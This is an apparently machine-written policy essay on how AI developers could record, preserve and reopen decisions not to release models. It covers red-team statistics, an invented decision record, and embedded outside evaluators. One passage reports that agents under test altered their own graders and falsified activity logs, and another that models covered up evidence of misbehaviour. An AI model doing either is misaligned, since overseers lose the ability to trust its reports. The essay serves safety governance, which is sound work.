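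This reversal is much better than most of those by AI developers because the majority directly answered the board's original fear that the papers would help someone make a dangerous virus. Members also recorded that the board would have to reconsider if the authors added information that would help someone make a virus both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. A later reader can see that the two sides disagreed mainly about how dangerous the mutated virus was, and can look for experiments that settle it.

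The board could only advise. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, Collins (2012) announced on 19 April that he and the health secretary agreed with the board, and gave their reasons. The journals published Kawaoka's paper in May and Fouchier's in June.

Published reasons do not prove that a review was fair. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained that officials had chosen the agenda and speakers to produce the result they wanted. The National Institutes of Health, which ran the process, had also paid for the research. But outsiders who share his suspicion can at least read the minority's case, written by people who saw the same evidence as the majority. No AI developer has published a split vote on whether to release a model, although recording one would take little effort.

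The board had fewer options than an AI developer usually has. Nobody can take back a published paper, so the decision resembled one about releasing open weights. The board wanted to give sensitive details only to scientists who needed them, but found that no workable system existed. A company that hosts its own model can give selected users access and later withdraw it.

### Architecture decision records

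Programmers use a simpler method for much less dramatic decisions, such as which database to build on. In *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (Cognitect, 2011), the programmer Michael Nygard wrote that newcomers to a project who don't know the reason for a puzzling choice can either accept it blindly or change it blindly. If they accept too many choices this way, the team becomes afraid to change anything, but changing one may break something the original choice protected.

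Nygard proposed a one- or two-page file for each important decision, written as if to a future developer. Apart from a title, it has four parts:

- **Context:** the facts and pressures behind the decision, in neutral language
- **Decision:** what the team will do
- **Status:** whether the decision is proposed, accepted or superseded
- **Consequences:** all the expected results, including the bad ones

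The team numbers the files in order and never reuses a number. When it reverses a decision, it keeps the old file, marks it "superseded" and adds a link to the new one.

Drivers at a hypothetical delivery company often lose their phones. In record 12, the programmers decide not to store customers' addresses on the phones, and note that the app will therefore fail where there is no signal. Two years later, drivers are complaining about these failures, and a new programmer wants to store the addresses. She reads in record 12 that the reason was lost phones, so she checks whether the company can now erase a lost phone remotely. If it can, she explains this in record 31 and marks record 12 as superseded. If it can't, she knows to fix that first. Either way, she doesn't need to find the people who made the original decision.

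*Architecture Decision Record* (2026), a guide on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, is stricter about editing and says that a team should never change the substance of a record it has accepted, only replace the record. The guide also recommends listing the serious alternatives, how confident the team was, and which changes in circumstances should make the team reconsider (reopening conditions).

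There is little evidence that these records work. Nygard reported that six to ten developers had joined projects that used them and that all of them appreciated the background. This shows that newcomers liked the records, but not that the newcomers made fewer bad reversals. The case for the format is mostly that the records take little effort to write and that people can't consult reasons that were never written down.

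AI companies could easily adopt the rule about superseded records. For example, a link from Anthropic's April 2026 announcement about Mythos Preview to the June release decision would have connected the original condition to the current access rules.

Software teams usually keep the files beside the code, where everyone on the project can read them. An AI company may not be able to share its reasons for withholding a model that widely, because they could include details of how to misuse the model, and the company's lawyers may worry about who else will read them.

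## What should a record of a decision not to release contain?

Programmers can document a design decision in a page or two, and a record of a decision not to release an AI model could be about as short. But its readers will be more critical. Few people care who chose a database, but a withheld model costs the company sales every month, and the next person to open the file may be looking for a reason to overturn the decision.

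Two papers from 2026 come close to proposing such a record. One focuses on who decided and who disagreed, and the other on what the reviewers believed about the danger.

### A named person and five stages

Rosenbacke and colleagues want a record of every important decision about a frontier system, written before anyone acts on it. It would cover five stages:

1. who supplied the evidence
2. who challenged the decision beforehand, and what they said
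3. who made the decision
4. whether anyone could still stop or undo it
5. what happened afterwards

The record should name the person responsible for the decision, because responsibility is otherwise hard to trace within a committee. Someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the outcome should challenge the decision, and the record should show whether the decision-maker accepted, overrode or ignored the challenge. If staff log an objection only after the decision, later readers learn that someone disagreed but not whether the objection could have changed it.

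An independent supervisor would read the whole record. The public would get a summary of who was responsible for the decision, whether anyone challenged it and what happened. The company could leave things out of the summary for a stated reason and period, but it could not hide that the record existed.

The proposal is mostly about decisions to go ahead, such as releasing a model or letting AI agents run. It doesn't require the decision-maker to write down what would change their mind, which is what someone reconsidering a decision not to release most needs to know. It also relies on a supervisor with powers that no AI company has yet given to an outsider.

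Naming one person as responsible can backfire too. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that people with too much personal exposure choose whatever is easiest to defend, like a surgeon who keeps the death rate down by refusing the sickest patients. A nervous executive could do the same by refusing every risky release. They propose judging the person on whether they disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings, rather than on how things turned out. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in companies keeping more records.

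### Commey's release memorandum

Commey suggests a memorandum for reviewers who are deciding how to release a model. In it they would:

- name the decision horizon, the period over which they are judging the effects
- list the groups the decision affects
- estimate each group's chance of having the ability, with and without a release
- give the evidence for how much harm or protection each group would produce with it
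- define what would reopen the decision

The record should state the period over which withholding is judged, because two reviewers could disagree about whether it works only because they have different periods in mind. With Commey's illustrative rates, sophisticated attackers have a 21% chance of finding a substitute for a withheld model within three months and an 85% chance within two years.

Commey also names four events that should each prompt a review before the next generation of models: new weights from abroad, a significant fall in the cost of running models, evidence that people have removed safeguards, and a failure to put promised protections in place. Reviewers are most likely to miss the last one because there is no visible event to alert them.

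The record should name a task and a price, because a "material" fall in cost is too vague. Commey cites estimates by the UK's AI Security Institute of what one long hacking exercise costs at advertised prices: about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. Whether the cost has already fallen enough to matter therefore depends on which model an attacker would use.

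The memorandum's main weakness is that it calls for probabilities nobody has measured. If a reviewer writes "35%", readers may mistake a guess for a finding, so a range with a note on its source would be safer. Commey's list also has no place for the decision owner or for objections, which are the strongest parts of the other proposal.

### What each field prevents

A record of a decision not to release should start with the exact model and kind of access that the company refused. When testing Mythos Preview, Anthropic used several snapshots (copies of a model saved at different points in training) and a "helpful only" version without safeguards. A result from one may not hold for another. The company has since sold individual models in two forms, Fable and Mythos, so "we decided not to release the model" could mean several different things. Without these details, a team can launch the same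 system under a new name, or people can mistake a refusal to release open weights for a ban on all outside use. This part of the record should also cover later models with the same ability.

The record should also include the date and the name of the decision's owner. A dated record stops people from improving their reasons in hindsight. Outsiders can't rule out that this happened with the decision not to release the first Claude. Naming an owner stops a model from staying unreleased just because people keep requesting more tests and nobody ever decides against release.

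The record should state the known weaknesses of its evidence, or later readers will trust a poor test too much. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) examined nine published safety documents and found only one result that gave exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. Even such counts can mislead. Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts had led its older model Claude 2 to give an answer worse than a standard refusal. It had sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. The share of harmful answers would be more useful, because answers are what users receive, but it can't be calculated from the published figures.

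The record should next state what harm the company fears and who could cause it. Without this, the company's later leaders can address the wrong concern, as Altman did when he defended erotica in ChatGPT on moral grounds. "Misuse" is too broad a description, because a decision not to release may still hold back amateurs after it stops delaying a hostile state.

The record should list the alternatives the company rejected, because somebody will propose them again. If reviewers considered releasing a weaker version or giving access only to hospitals, the next team should know why they turned it down. The list also shows whether reviewers considered anything between full release and no release.

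The record should include objections from both supporters and opponents of release, with a written answer to each. The senior officials who approved the *Challenger* launch never learned that engineers still opposed it, and a record with an objections field would have made that harder to leave out. There can also be good arguments against withholding a model, such as those of a security team that needs it to defend hospitals. If the record contains only the case for caution, readers may reasonably conclude that nobody considered the downsides of withholding the model.

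A review date stops a refusal from lasting for years out of habit. Rosenbacke and colleagues point to sunset clauses, under which a law lapses unless legislators renew it, and want AI agents' permissions to expire in the same way. A refusal to release should instead stand until the owner or a successor decides otherwise. If it lapsed on the review date, the company could end up releasing a dangerous model because nobody held the review.

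The last field separates what the company may publish from what it must keep private. Deciding this at the start prevents both a public explanation that leaves out the real reason and a record so sensitive that nobody inside the company can read it. The company can usually publish the access it refused, the general reason, the conditions and the review date. It should keep attack methods and test questions private because, as Rosenbacke and colleagues admit, a decision record also describes a weakness. They would also keep challengers' names private so that junior staff can object safely.

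### A condition that someone can fail

The reopening condition is the hardest field to write well. A condition such as "We will reconsider when safeguards are strong enough" is too vague, because no test result could show that the company had failed to meet it. Anthropic's April condition for Mythos-class models had this problem.

A measurable condition for reconsidering release specifies a test, a pass mark and who runs the test. An example is "We will reconsider if outside testers make 300 independent attempts to get hacking help and none succeeds." If the condition is met, the developer reconsiders but may still decide against release, because the review may reveal a different danger, as Anthropic's June review did with biology.

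A condition can be checkable without being statistical, like OpenAI's requirement that a speaker consent before anyone copies their voice. When the evidence is people's judgement, as with the testers who thought the flattering GPT-4o update felt slightly off, the record can name who will judge the new version and what question they will answer.

### What 300 failed attacks show

The number 300 comes from a simple calculation. Suppose each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding and the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the others. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

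(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

| Independent attempts, all failed | Success rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

If the true success rate were 1%, testers would see 300 failures in a row only about 5% of the time. They would see 30 failures in a row 74% of the time, so 30 failed attempts are hardly evidence against a 1% rate.

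Medical researchers use the same rule when no patient in a trial suffers a particular side effect. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who combine trial results, recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for the effect, how many patients they studied and for how long. Drug-safety specialists also apply the rule to subgroups such as age groups, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. An AI company should likewise apply it to each category of test request. If only 30 of its 300 requests concern hacking and none succeeds, the company has shown that the success rate for hacking is below 10%, not below 1%.

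Even a 1% success rate for attacks may be too high a pass mark. An attacker who makes 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of success, will succeed at least once about 63% of the time. If the company closes the account after five attempts, that chance falls to about 5%, at least until the attacker opens another account. So the pass mark makes sense only alongside a limit on the number of attempts.

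A run of clean tests can't feasibly rule out very rare disasters. Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as the most that anyone could feasibly run, but ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000. If one success in 100,000 would be catastrophic, the company should base its reopening condition on another kind of evidence, such as proof that only vetted people can reach the model.

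### Why skilled attackers break the rule

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but a skilled attacker learns something about the safeguard from a failure and uses it in the next attempt. The hundredth attempt may be far more likely to succeed than the first, and once the attacker finds a method that works, it may work on almost every request. A single constant *p* doesn't fit a hundred failures followed by a hundred successes.

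Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred messages, each based on the reply to the last. To get a second trial, the company has to start again with a different person who hasn't seen the first one's notes. One failed campaign is very weak evidence, since by the exact formula it rules out only success rates above 95%. The private bug bounty on Fable 5 produced no jailbreak in 2,000 submissions, so the 3/*n* rule, applied naively, would rule out success rates above 0.15%. But people who submit repeatedly learn as they go, so the number of independent trials was probably closer to the number of contestants.

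Fixed lists of questions have a milder version of the problem, because testers often write them as variations on a few templates. Suppose 300 questions come from 30 templates, ten from each, and answers within a template have a correlation of 0.1. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9. This leaves the equivalent of about 158 independent questions and raises the bound from 1% to roughly 1.9%. Kaur warns that the correction is only approximate, though it is right that the correlation raises the bound.

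Testers can also fail because they aren't very good. The company can check this by having similar testers attack a system with a known weakness. Suppose expert teams break 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. A failed attack is then nine times as likely on a safe system as on an unsafe one, which is strong evidence of safety. If the teams instead break 85% of safe systems, a failed attack is only 1.5 times as likely on a safe system, and even five in a row are slightly weaker evidence than one in the first case.

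A company can measure how much effort it takes to get past its safeguards, as well as how often attempts succeed. *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute, describes how testers could estimate the effort a criminal would need, and then use a model to estimate how many criminals it would deter. For adaptive attackers, "no team succeeds within 40 hours" is often a more natural pass mark than a percentage.

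### An invented record

Everything in this example is invented, including the company (Tamarisk), its model (Wren 4), the people and the figures.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | No. 14, 9 March 2027. In force |
| Model and access | Wren 4, snapshot of 26 February, with version 2 safeguards. No general availability and no open weights. Staff and six security firms keep their access. Also covers any later Tamarisk model that does as well on the network test below |
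| Decision owner | Paula Strand, chief technology officer |
| Evidence | Wren 4 took over a simulated company network in 14 of 40 runs; Wren 3 did so in none of 40. Outside teams got past the safeguards in 3 of 5 campaigns, the fastest in 11 hours |
| Known weaknesses | All 40 runs used the same network, with no human defenders. Five campaigns are too few to give a reliable rate |
| Harm feared | Over the next 12 months, small criminal groups without a skilled hacker could break into clinics and small firms. Withholding Wren 4 will probably not slow down state agencies |
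| Alternatives rejected | Release with current safeguards: too easy to break. Block all security work: the block failed in testing and would also stop defenders. No outside access: the six firms are using the model to fix real flaws |
| Objection from sales | "A rival will sell an equal model by summer." Answer: if so, condition B reopens the question |
| Objection from a security researcher | "One of the six firms could leak its access." Answer: Tamarisk approves each user and checks the logs weekly. Strand accepts the remaining risk |
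| Reopening condition A | New safeguards stop all 300 newly written hacking tasks, each from a different template. None of 30 outside teams, working separately for 40 hours each, gets help with a complete break-in. Ten similar teams must break the version 2 safeguards at least five times, to show that such teams can find a weakness |
| Reopening condition B | A model that anyone can buy or download takes over the same network in at least 14 of 40 runs, with its usual safeguards on |
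| Review date | 9 September 2027, even if neither condition is met. The refusal stands until the owner changes it |
| Public | The access refused, the general reason, the conditions and the review date. Private: attack methods, test tasks and objectors' names |

In June a product manager asks for Wren 4's release because a rival has launched something similar. Strand's staff run the rival's model on the network, and it succeeds in 3 of 40 runs, which is well short of condition B. They then test Tamarisk's new safeguards, which stop all 300 tasks, but 2 of the 30 teams get past them. From 2 successes in 30, Strand can conclude only that the rate is probably below about 20%. The condition required no successes, so the refusal stands. The testing takes weeks and costs money, but staff can work from the conditions set in March instead of guessing what Strand meant.

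### When a condition proves wrong

The strongest objection to setting conditions for reconsideration in advance is that people do it badly. A test can measure the wrong thing or miss a new kind of attack, and its pass mark can be too strict or too lax. A company bound to a bad condition could withhold a useful model for years, or have to reconsider releasing a dangerous one because it technically met the condition.

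Staff can also game a condition. They might train the safeguards on the test tasks, hire weak testers, or repeat the test until the safeguards pass. If each expert team has a 10% chance of breaking a safeguard, the safeguard has about a 4% chance of surviving 30 teams working independently. Over ten such tests, its chance of surviving at least one is about 35%. The record should therefore list every test, including failed ones, and what the engineers changed between tests. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect people to game the measures they propose from the day those measures matter, so they want the supervisor to keep raw logs and publish any change to the counting rules.

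The best reply is to let the company change a condition, but only by a dated amendment that gives the reasons and leaves the old text in place. Suppose in July a Tamarisk engineer discovers that Wren 4 used the same forgotten password in all 14 successful runs. The network test was easier than anyone had realised, so the threshold in condition B is wrong. Strand has a better network built, and Wren 4 takes it over in 6 of 40 runs. She then signs an amendment dated 20 July, which explains the mistake, describes the new network and replaces 14 with 6. She should also reconsider whether the original refusal is justified, since part of the evidence for it is weaker than it seemed.

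By contrast, an amendment to condition A to allow up to three successes, proposed the week after two teams got through, might have an honest argument behind it, but anyone reading the dates could see that the staff already knew the result. For much the same reason, Kaur recommends that developers publish their decision criteria before they make decisions about deployment. A company could go further and apply stricter conditions immediately, but looser ones only to tests that haven't started.

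None of this stops an executive who is determined to release the model, since that executive may also be able to sign the amendment. But the executive can't then claim to have met the original condition. If a condition needs a fourth amendment in a year, the reviewers probably don't understand the danger well enough to put a number on it, and they would do better to withdraw the condition and explain why.

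## How can the record be preserved and made to count in later decisions?

A measurable condition for reopening a decision is of little use if nobody can find the record or the company can no longer run the required test. In the invented example, Paula Strand could correct the faulty threshold only because Tamarisk still had the February snapshot of Wren 4.

### What to keep besides the memo

| Material | Why a later reviewer needs it | Who should be able to open it |
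|---|---|---|
| The exact snapshot of the model | To repeat old tests, or try new ones on the old model | A few staff with security clearance |
| Test tasks, scoring rules and the software that ran them | To tell a safer model from an easier test | Testers, but not the people training the next model |
| Full logs of the tests | To check the scores and count the independent attempts | Reviewers |
| Safeguard settings, such as filters and system prompts | To know which defences the attackers got past | Reviewers and the engineers who build safeguards |
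| The decision record, with objections and answers | To know the reasons | Anyone who might propose a release |

Test logs need protection from the models being tested. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that AI agents being tested at OpenAI in 2026 altered the software that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. A developer should therefore write its logs to storage that the model can't reach. In October METR recommended treating the tools that record what models do as security-critical infrastructure, because models had begun to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

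Some of this material is too dangerous to share widely, above all working attacks and the model itself. For the rest, a company could borrow a distinction from Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. A security vulnerability is a problem that attackers could soon use to do real harm and that the developer can fix, such as a universal jailbreak. Transluce tells the developer about these before it tells the public. It classes most of the problems it finds with models as behavioural. A company using this distinction could restrict access to its records of jailbreaks and let all staff read why it withheld a chatbot that flattered people.

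Giving a copy of the record to an outside organisation protects it from the company's neglect but creates another target for thieves. METR, for example, reported two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### Who keeps it, and how changes stay visible

The team that made a decision is a poor choice for sole keeper of the record, because companies reorganise teams, as OpenAI did with Preparedness. A corporate secretary, who already keeps the board's minutes, would be safer. When a decision owner leaves, the keeper can ask the company to name a successor, then add that name to the record.

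Readers also need to see what has changed since the first version. METR (2026) did this well in its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report. Anthropic planned to revise the report in response, so METR published both its original review and an updated one, listed the differences, and recommended that people read the original. In March METR had also published separate reviews of two versions of an Anthropic report on sabotage, dated 11 February and 3 March.

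A company can keep a record secret and still prove later that the text hasn't changed. The company runs the finished file through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly work back from the string to the text. The company publishes the string on the day of the decision. Years later, anyone who is allowed to see the file can repeat the calculation and compare the result with the published string.

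If Anthropic had done this in 2022, it could now prove what reasons it recorded at the time for holding back the first Claude. The method does not show that a record is honest or complete. A company could also write two contradictory memos, publish a string for each and later produce whichever is more convenient, so it should number its records and tell an auditor how many there are.

### Keeping the weights of old models

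In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it had released to the public, and of future models in significant internal use, for at least as long as the company exists. Its reasons, which had little to do with release decisions, were that some users are attached to particular models, that researchers may want to study old ones, and that models might behave badly to avoid replacement or might have interests of their own. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and to record any preferences they express.

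The promise probably covers Claude Mythos Preview, because Anthropic's staff used it widely. It would not cover a model that Anthropic finished and shelved before staff had used it much.

Weights let a later reviewer run the old model again, but they don't include the filters that surrounded it, the tests or the reasons for the decision. To repeat the Firefox test with Mythos Preview, a reviewer in 2030 would also need the old version of Firefox and the instructions the testers gave the model. Even a perfect repetition would not show why Anthropic found the risk too great in April 2026 or what alternatives it considered.

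Keeping the weights of a withheld model is also risky, because thieves may steal them or a later executive may release them. A developer could delete the weights instead, as Meta deleted its face templates, but it would then have no way to find out whether its first judgement was right.

### A procedure for reopening a decision

Suppose that by November 2027 Strand has left Tamarisk, and a product manager wants to sell Wren 5, which does as well on the network test as Wren 4. A sound review would go like this:

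1. **Request.** The manager files a page saying which decision it concerns and what has changed. If nothing has changed, the review stops here, unless the manager can show that the first decision was a mistake.
2. **Retrieval.** The keeper of the records, and not the manager, finds record 14 and its amendment, and checks whether any other refusal covers Wren 5.
3. **Answers.** The product team answers each original reason in writing, with evidence. "Small criminal groups could break into clinics" needs an answer about small criminal groups.
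4. **Response.** The people who objected in March get a week to comment, including any who have left and are willing to help. The security researcher might point out that Tamarisk still hasn't solved the problem of leaked access. If an objector can't be reached, someone with no stake in the product argues that side.
5. **Decision.** An executive who does not run the product, and whose bonus does not depend on it, decides.
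6. **New record.** The keeper files the result as record 22 and links the two records in both directions. If Tamarisk releases the model, record 14 gets the status "superseded". If it refuses again, record 22 shows the next manager which arguments have already failed.

No leading developer has published a procedure with all six steps, though several have something close to one of them. OpenAI's framework requires staff to reassess a model when a major change in how people can use it makes the old reports outdated, which resembles a request. In June Anthropic addressed its main reason for withholding Mythos Preview, but no published rule required it to. On the fifth step, OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which is separate from management, can stop a release. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make its release decisions, and a chief executive is to some extent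 the sponsor of every product. On the fourth step, no leading developer has said publicly that it goes back to the people who objected the first time.

A company under pressure may be tempted to change the procedure itself. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepted that developers must sometimes loosen their rules, since otherwise they would never dare to write strict ones. But he thought they should need much stronger reasons to do so while a decision is pending, and should accept some real drawbacks even from a rule that now looks foolish to them. Tamarisk could apply this by using a looser procedure only for requests filed after the change.

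### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

A company could follow every step and still leave the awkward parts out of its record. An outsider who can read the internal documents might notice the omissions. In September 2026 Amodei promised to bring in embedded evaluators, outside staff who work inside a company with access much like an employee's. Altman soon made a similar pledge.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the main argument for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Outsiders used to test a finished model shortly before its release. That misses dangers that arise while staff are already using the model, as well as the company's own procedures, which affect many risks as much as the model does. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can follow the decisions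 that govern how a company builds and deploys its models, and can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Such evaluators could compare a release with an earlier decision not to release.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work on these terms. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can redact some of what they publish but cannot veto it. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't make everything public because some information would help attackers or is commercially sensitive, so it wants outsiders to examine that information and publish their reasoning.

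The evaluators' independence depends partly on who pays them. METR does not take payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it free access to their models, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture, another of its evaluators. Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thought pooled or government funding would be better.

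Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered no, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges doubted that METR's staff would pass the independence rules for accountants. These are reasonable worries about METR as a regulator, but they matter less for a narrower job, such as confirming that a record exists and that its public summary is accurate.

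### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI named four embedded assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a separate task.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice (six people, four months) | Two reports |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour (six weeks from early December) | One report, on released models only |
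| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, and perhaps later its monitoring systems | Its findings |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Some findings, though the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI can ask Apollo and Transluce to redact confidential information. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may not do this merely because a finding is unfavourable. The terms also allow Apollo to publish what it learned from interviewing an employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI also wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors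 should test* (Constantin, 2026).

Transluce has disclosed the terms of its pilot with OpenAI in unusual detail. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes no payment, OpenAI must approve the staff Transluce sends, and Transluce will publish a list of the access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Transluce will study at least one model that only OpenAI's employees can use, but under the agreement it cannot publish results about such models.

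That last term matters most for decisions not to release, because Transluce can't write about a model that OpenAI keeps from everyone outside. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee, which can stop a release. If Transluce found that a withheld model was more dangerous than OpenAI's tests suggested, the committee would know but the public wouldn't.

In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said the programme fell well short of Altman's pledge of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no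 standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to talk to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

The lack of Slack access seriously limits anyone reconstructing a decision like the launch of the flattering GPT-4o update. An assessor with only the formal documents would probably get the company's vaguer account of the testers' warning.

Neither company's published terms let the evaluators stop a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare the evaluators with bank supervisors, who also work inside the institutions they watch but can escalate from questions to warnings to orders. They want outsiders to have the power to halt a short, published list of actions, including the release of a model above a stated level of ability. Such a power may go unused. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that the Swiss regulator had worried about Credit Suisse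 for years but had never used its strongest power when the bank collapsed in 2023.

### What METR found and what readers could not see

METR's reviews show what an outsider can do with access to private documents. For its March review of the sabotage report, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and a draft of the company's internal review. METR says it also got answers to more than two dozen questions.

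METR's May review was more critical. Anthropic had concluded, based partly on a staff survey, that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the survey was too small to show much and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since, but thought the report's evidence "inadequate to establish this". A later reader therefore knows that the judgement was probably right and that the original argument for it was weak, and both facts matter when deciding whether the same argument will work for a stronger model.

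Outsiders can also compare what a company writes privately with what it tells the public. METR's figure of 1.97 had already shown how much Anthropic's public "less than 2" left out. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic was also less certain in its private report. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor". Without METR, readers would have had only the firmer public statement.

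METR's longest study of this kind began in August, before Anthropic announced the new terms, and lasted eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who interviewed about fifteen employees and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and that METR lacked unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

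Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them, saying that this material could help other developers go faster. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see how much is missing. They still have to trust METR's judgement about what the missing evidence means.

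The reasons for redaction vary with the subject. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted. A record of a decision not to release might well be easier to publish than a study of how fast a company is improving its models, because the reasons for a refusal seldom help a rival build anything.

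The reviews on METR's public list examine risk reports, models and monitoring systems, but none is about a decision to withhold a model. METR could probably review such a decision in the same way if a company shared it in writing.

### Lawsuits, candour and delay

Fear of lawsuits is a weak reason not to keep a record, because staff will still describe the danger in messages that a court can demand. Without a proper record, the company will have no reasoned response to present alongside those alarming messages.

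Legislators could also protect some records from disclosure in court. Since 2005, American hospitals have been able to report errors to approved safety organisations, and courts generally can't make them hand over those reports. This protection doesn't cover ordinary medical records. A similar rule for AI companies would encourage frank records but leave victims with less evidence.

People may also say less when they know someone is taking notes. The best evidence comes from the committee that sets American interest rates. In 1993 its members learned that staff had kept full transcripts of their meetings, and the committee agreed to publish them after five years. Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found in 2008 that members then became less willing to voice disagreement with the chairman. In 2018 Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat found that less experienced members conformed more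 but also came better prepared, and judged that the preparation mattered more.

The transcripts had existed for years before 1993, but from then on members knew the public would read them. An AI company can reduce the problem by publishing only a summary and keeping the full discussion and the names of objectors private.

Sometimes a release can't wait, for instance when a hospital under attack needs a withheld model to find the intruder. In such a case, one executive can give named people access for 72 hours, write a paragraph explaining why, and complete the full record afterwards. Withdrawing a dangerous product should need no paperwork in advance. A general public release is rarely urgent in this way. Google was in a hurry to launch Bard because of ChatGPT, but taking a few days to answer the reviewers who wanted to block it would have harmed nobody outside the company.

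### Whether records change decisions

The most troubling objection is that the record will become a form people fill in after they have decided. Organisations often adopt a procedure because it makes them look responsible, then go on making decisions as before. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that "the name is decoration" if a record can't lead to any correction or penalty.

Hospitals have tried something similar, with mixed results. In 2009 a study of eight hospitals around the world found that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8% when staff began using a safety checklist. In 2014 a study of 101 hospitals in Ontario, which had adopted checklists under government pressure, found no significant fall (0.71% to 0.65%). Some of the Ontario staff may have ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist called for, or the first study may have overestimated the benefit.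 Neither study randomly assigned hospitals to use the checklist.

Writing things down early has better support. In 1999 the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on people who had to justify their choices. People tended to think more carefully if they knew this beforehand and didn't know what their audience wanted to hear, while those who found out afterwards tended to defend whatever they had chosen. Medical trials provide similar evidence. In 2015 Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin found that 17 of 30 large American heart trials published before 2000 reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main measure in advance. Trials also changed in other ways over those years, so registration may explain only part of the drop.

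There is very little evidence on whether written records affect AI release decisions. No published study appears to have compared decisions made with and without one, and there are too few public cases for outsiders to make the comparison. METR's May review led Anthropic to plan changes to a report, which shows that outside criticism can improve a document, but not that a document has ever changed a decision about a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that the theories behind their proposal don't establish that it would work.
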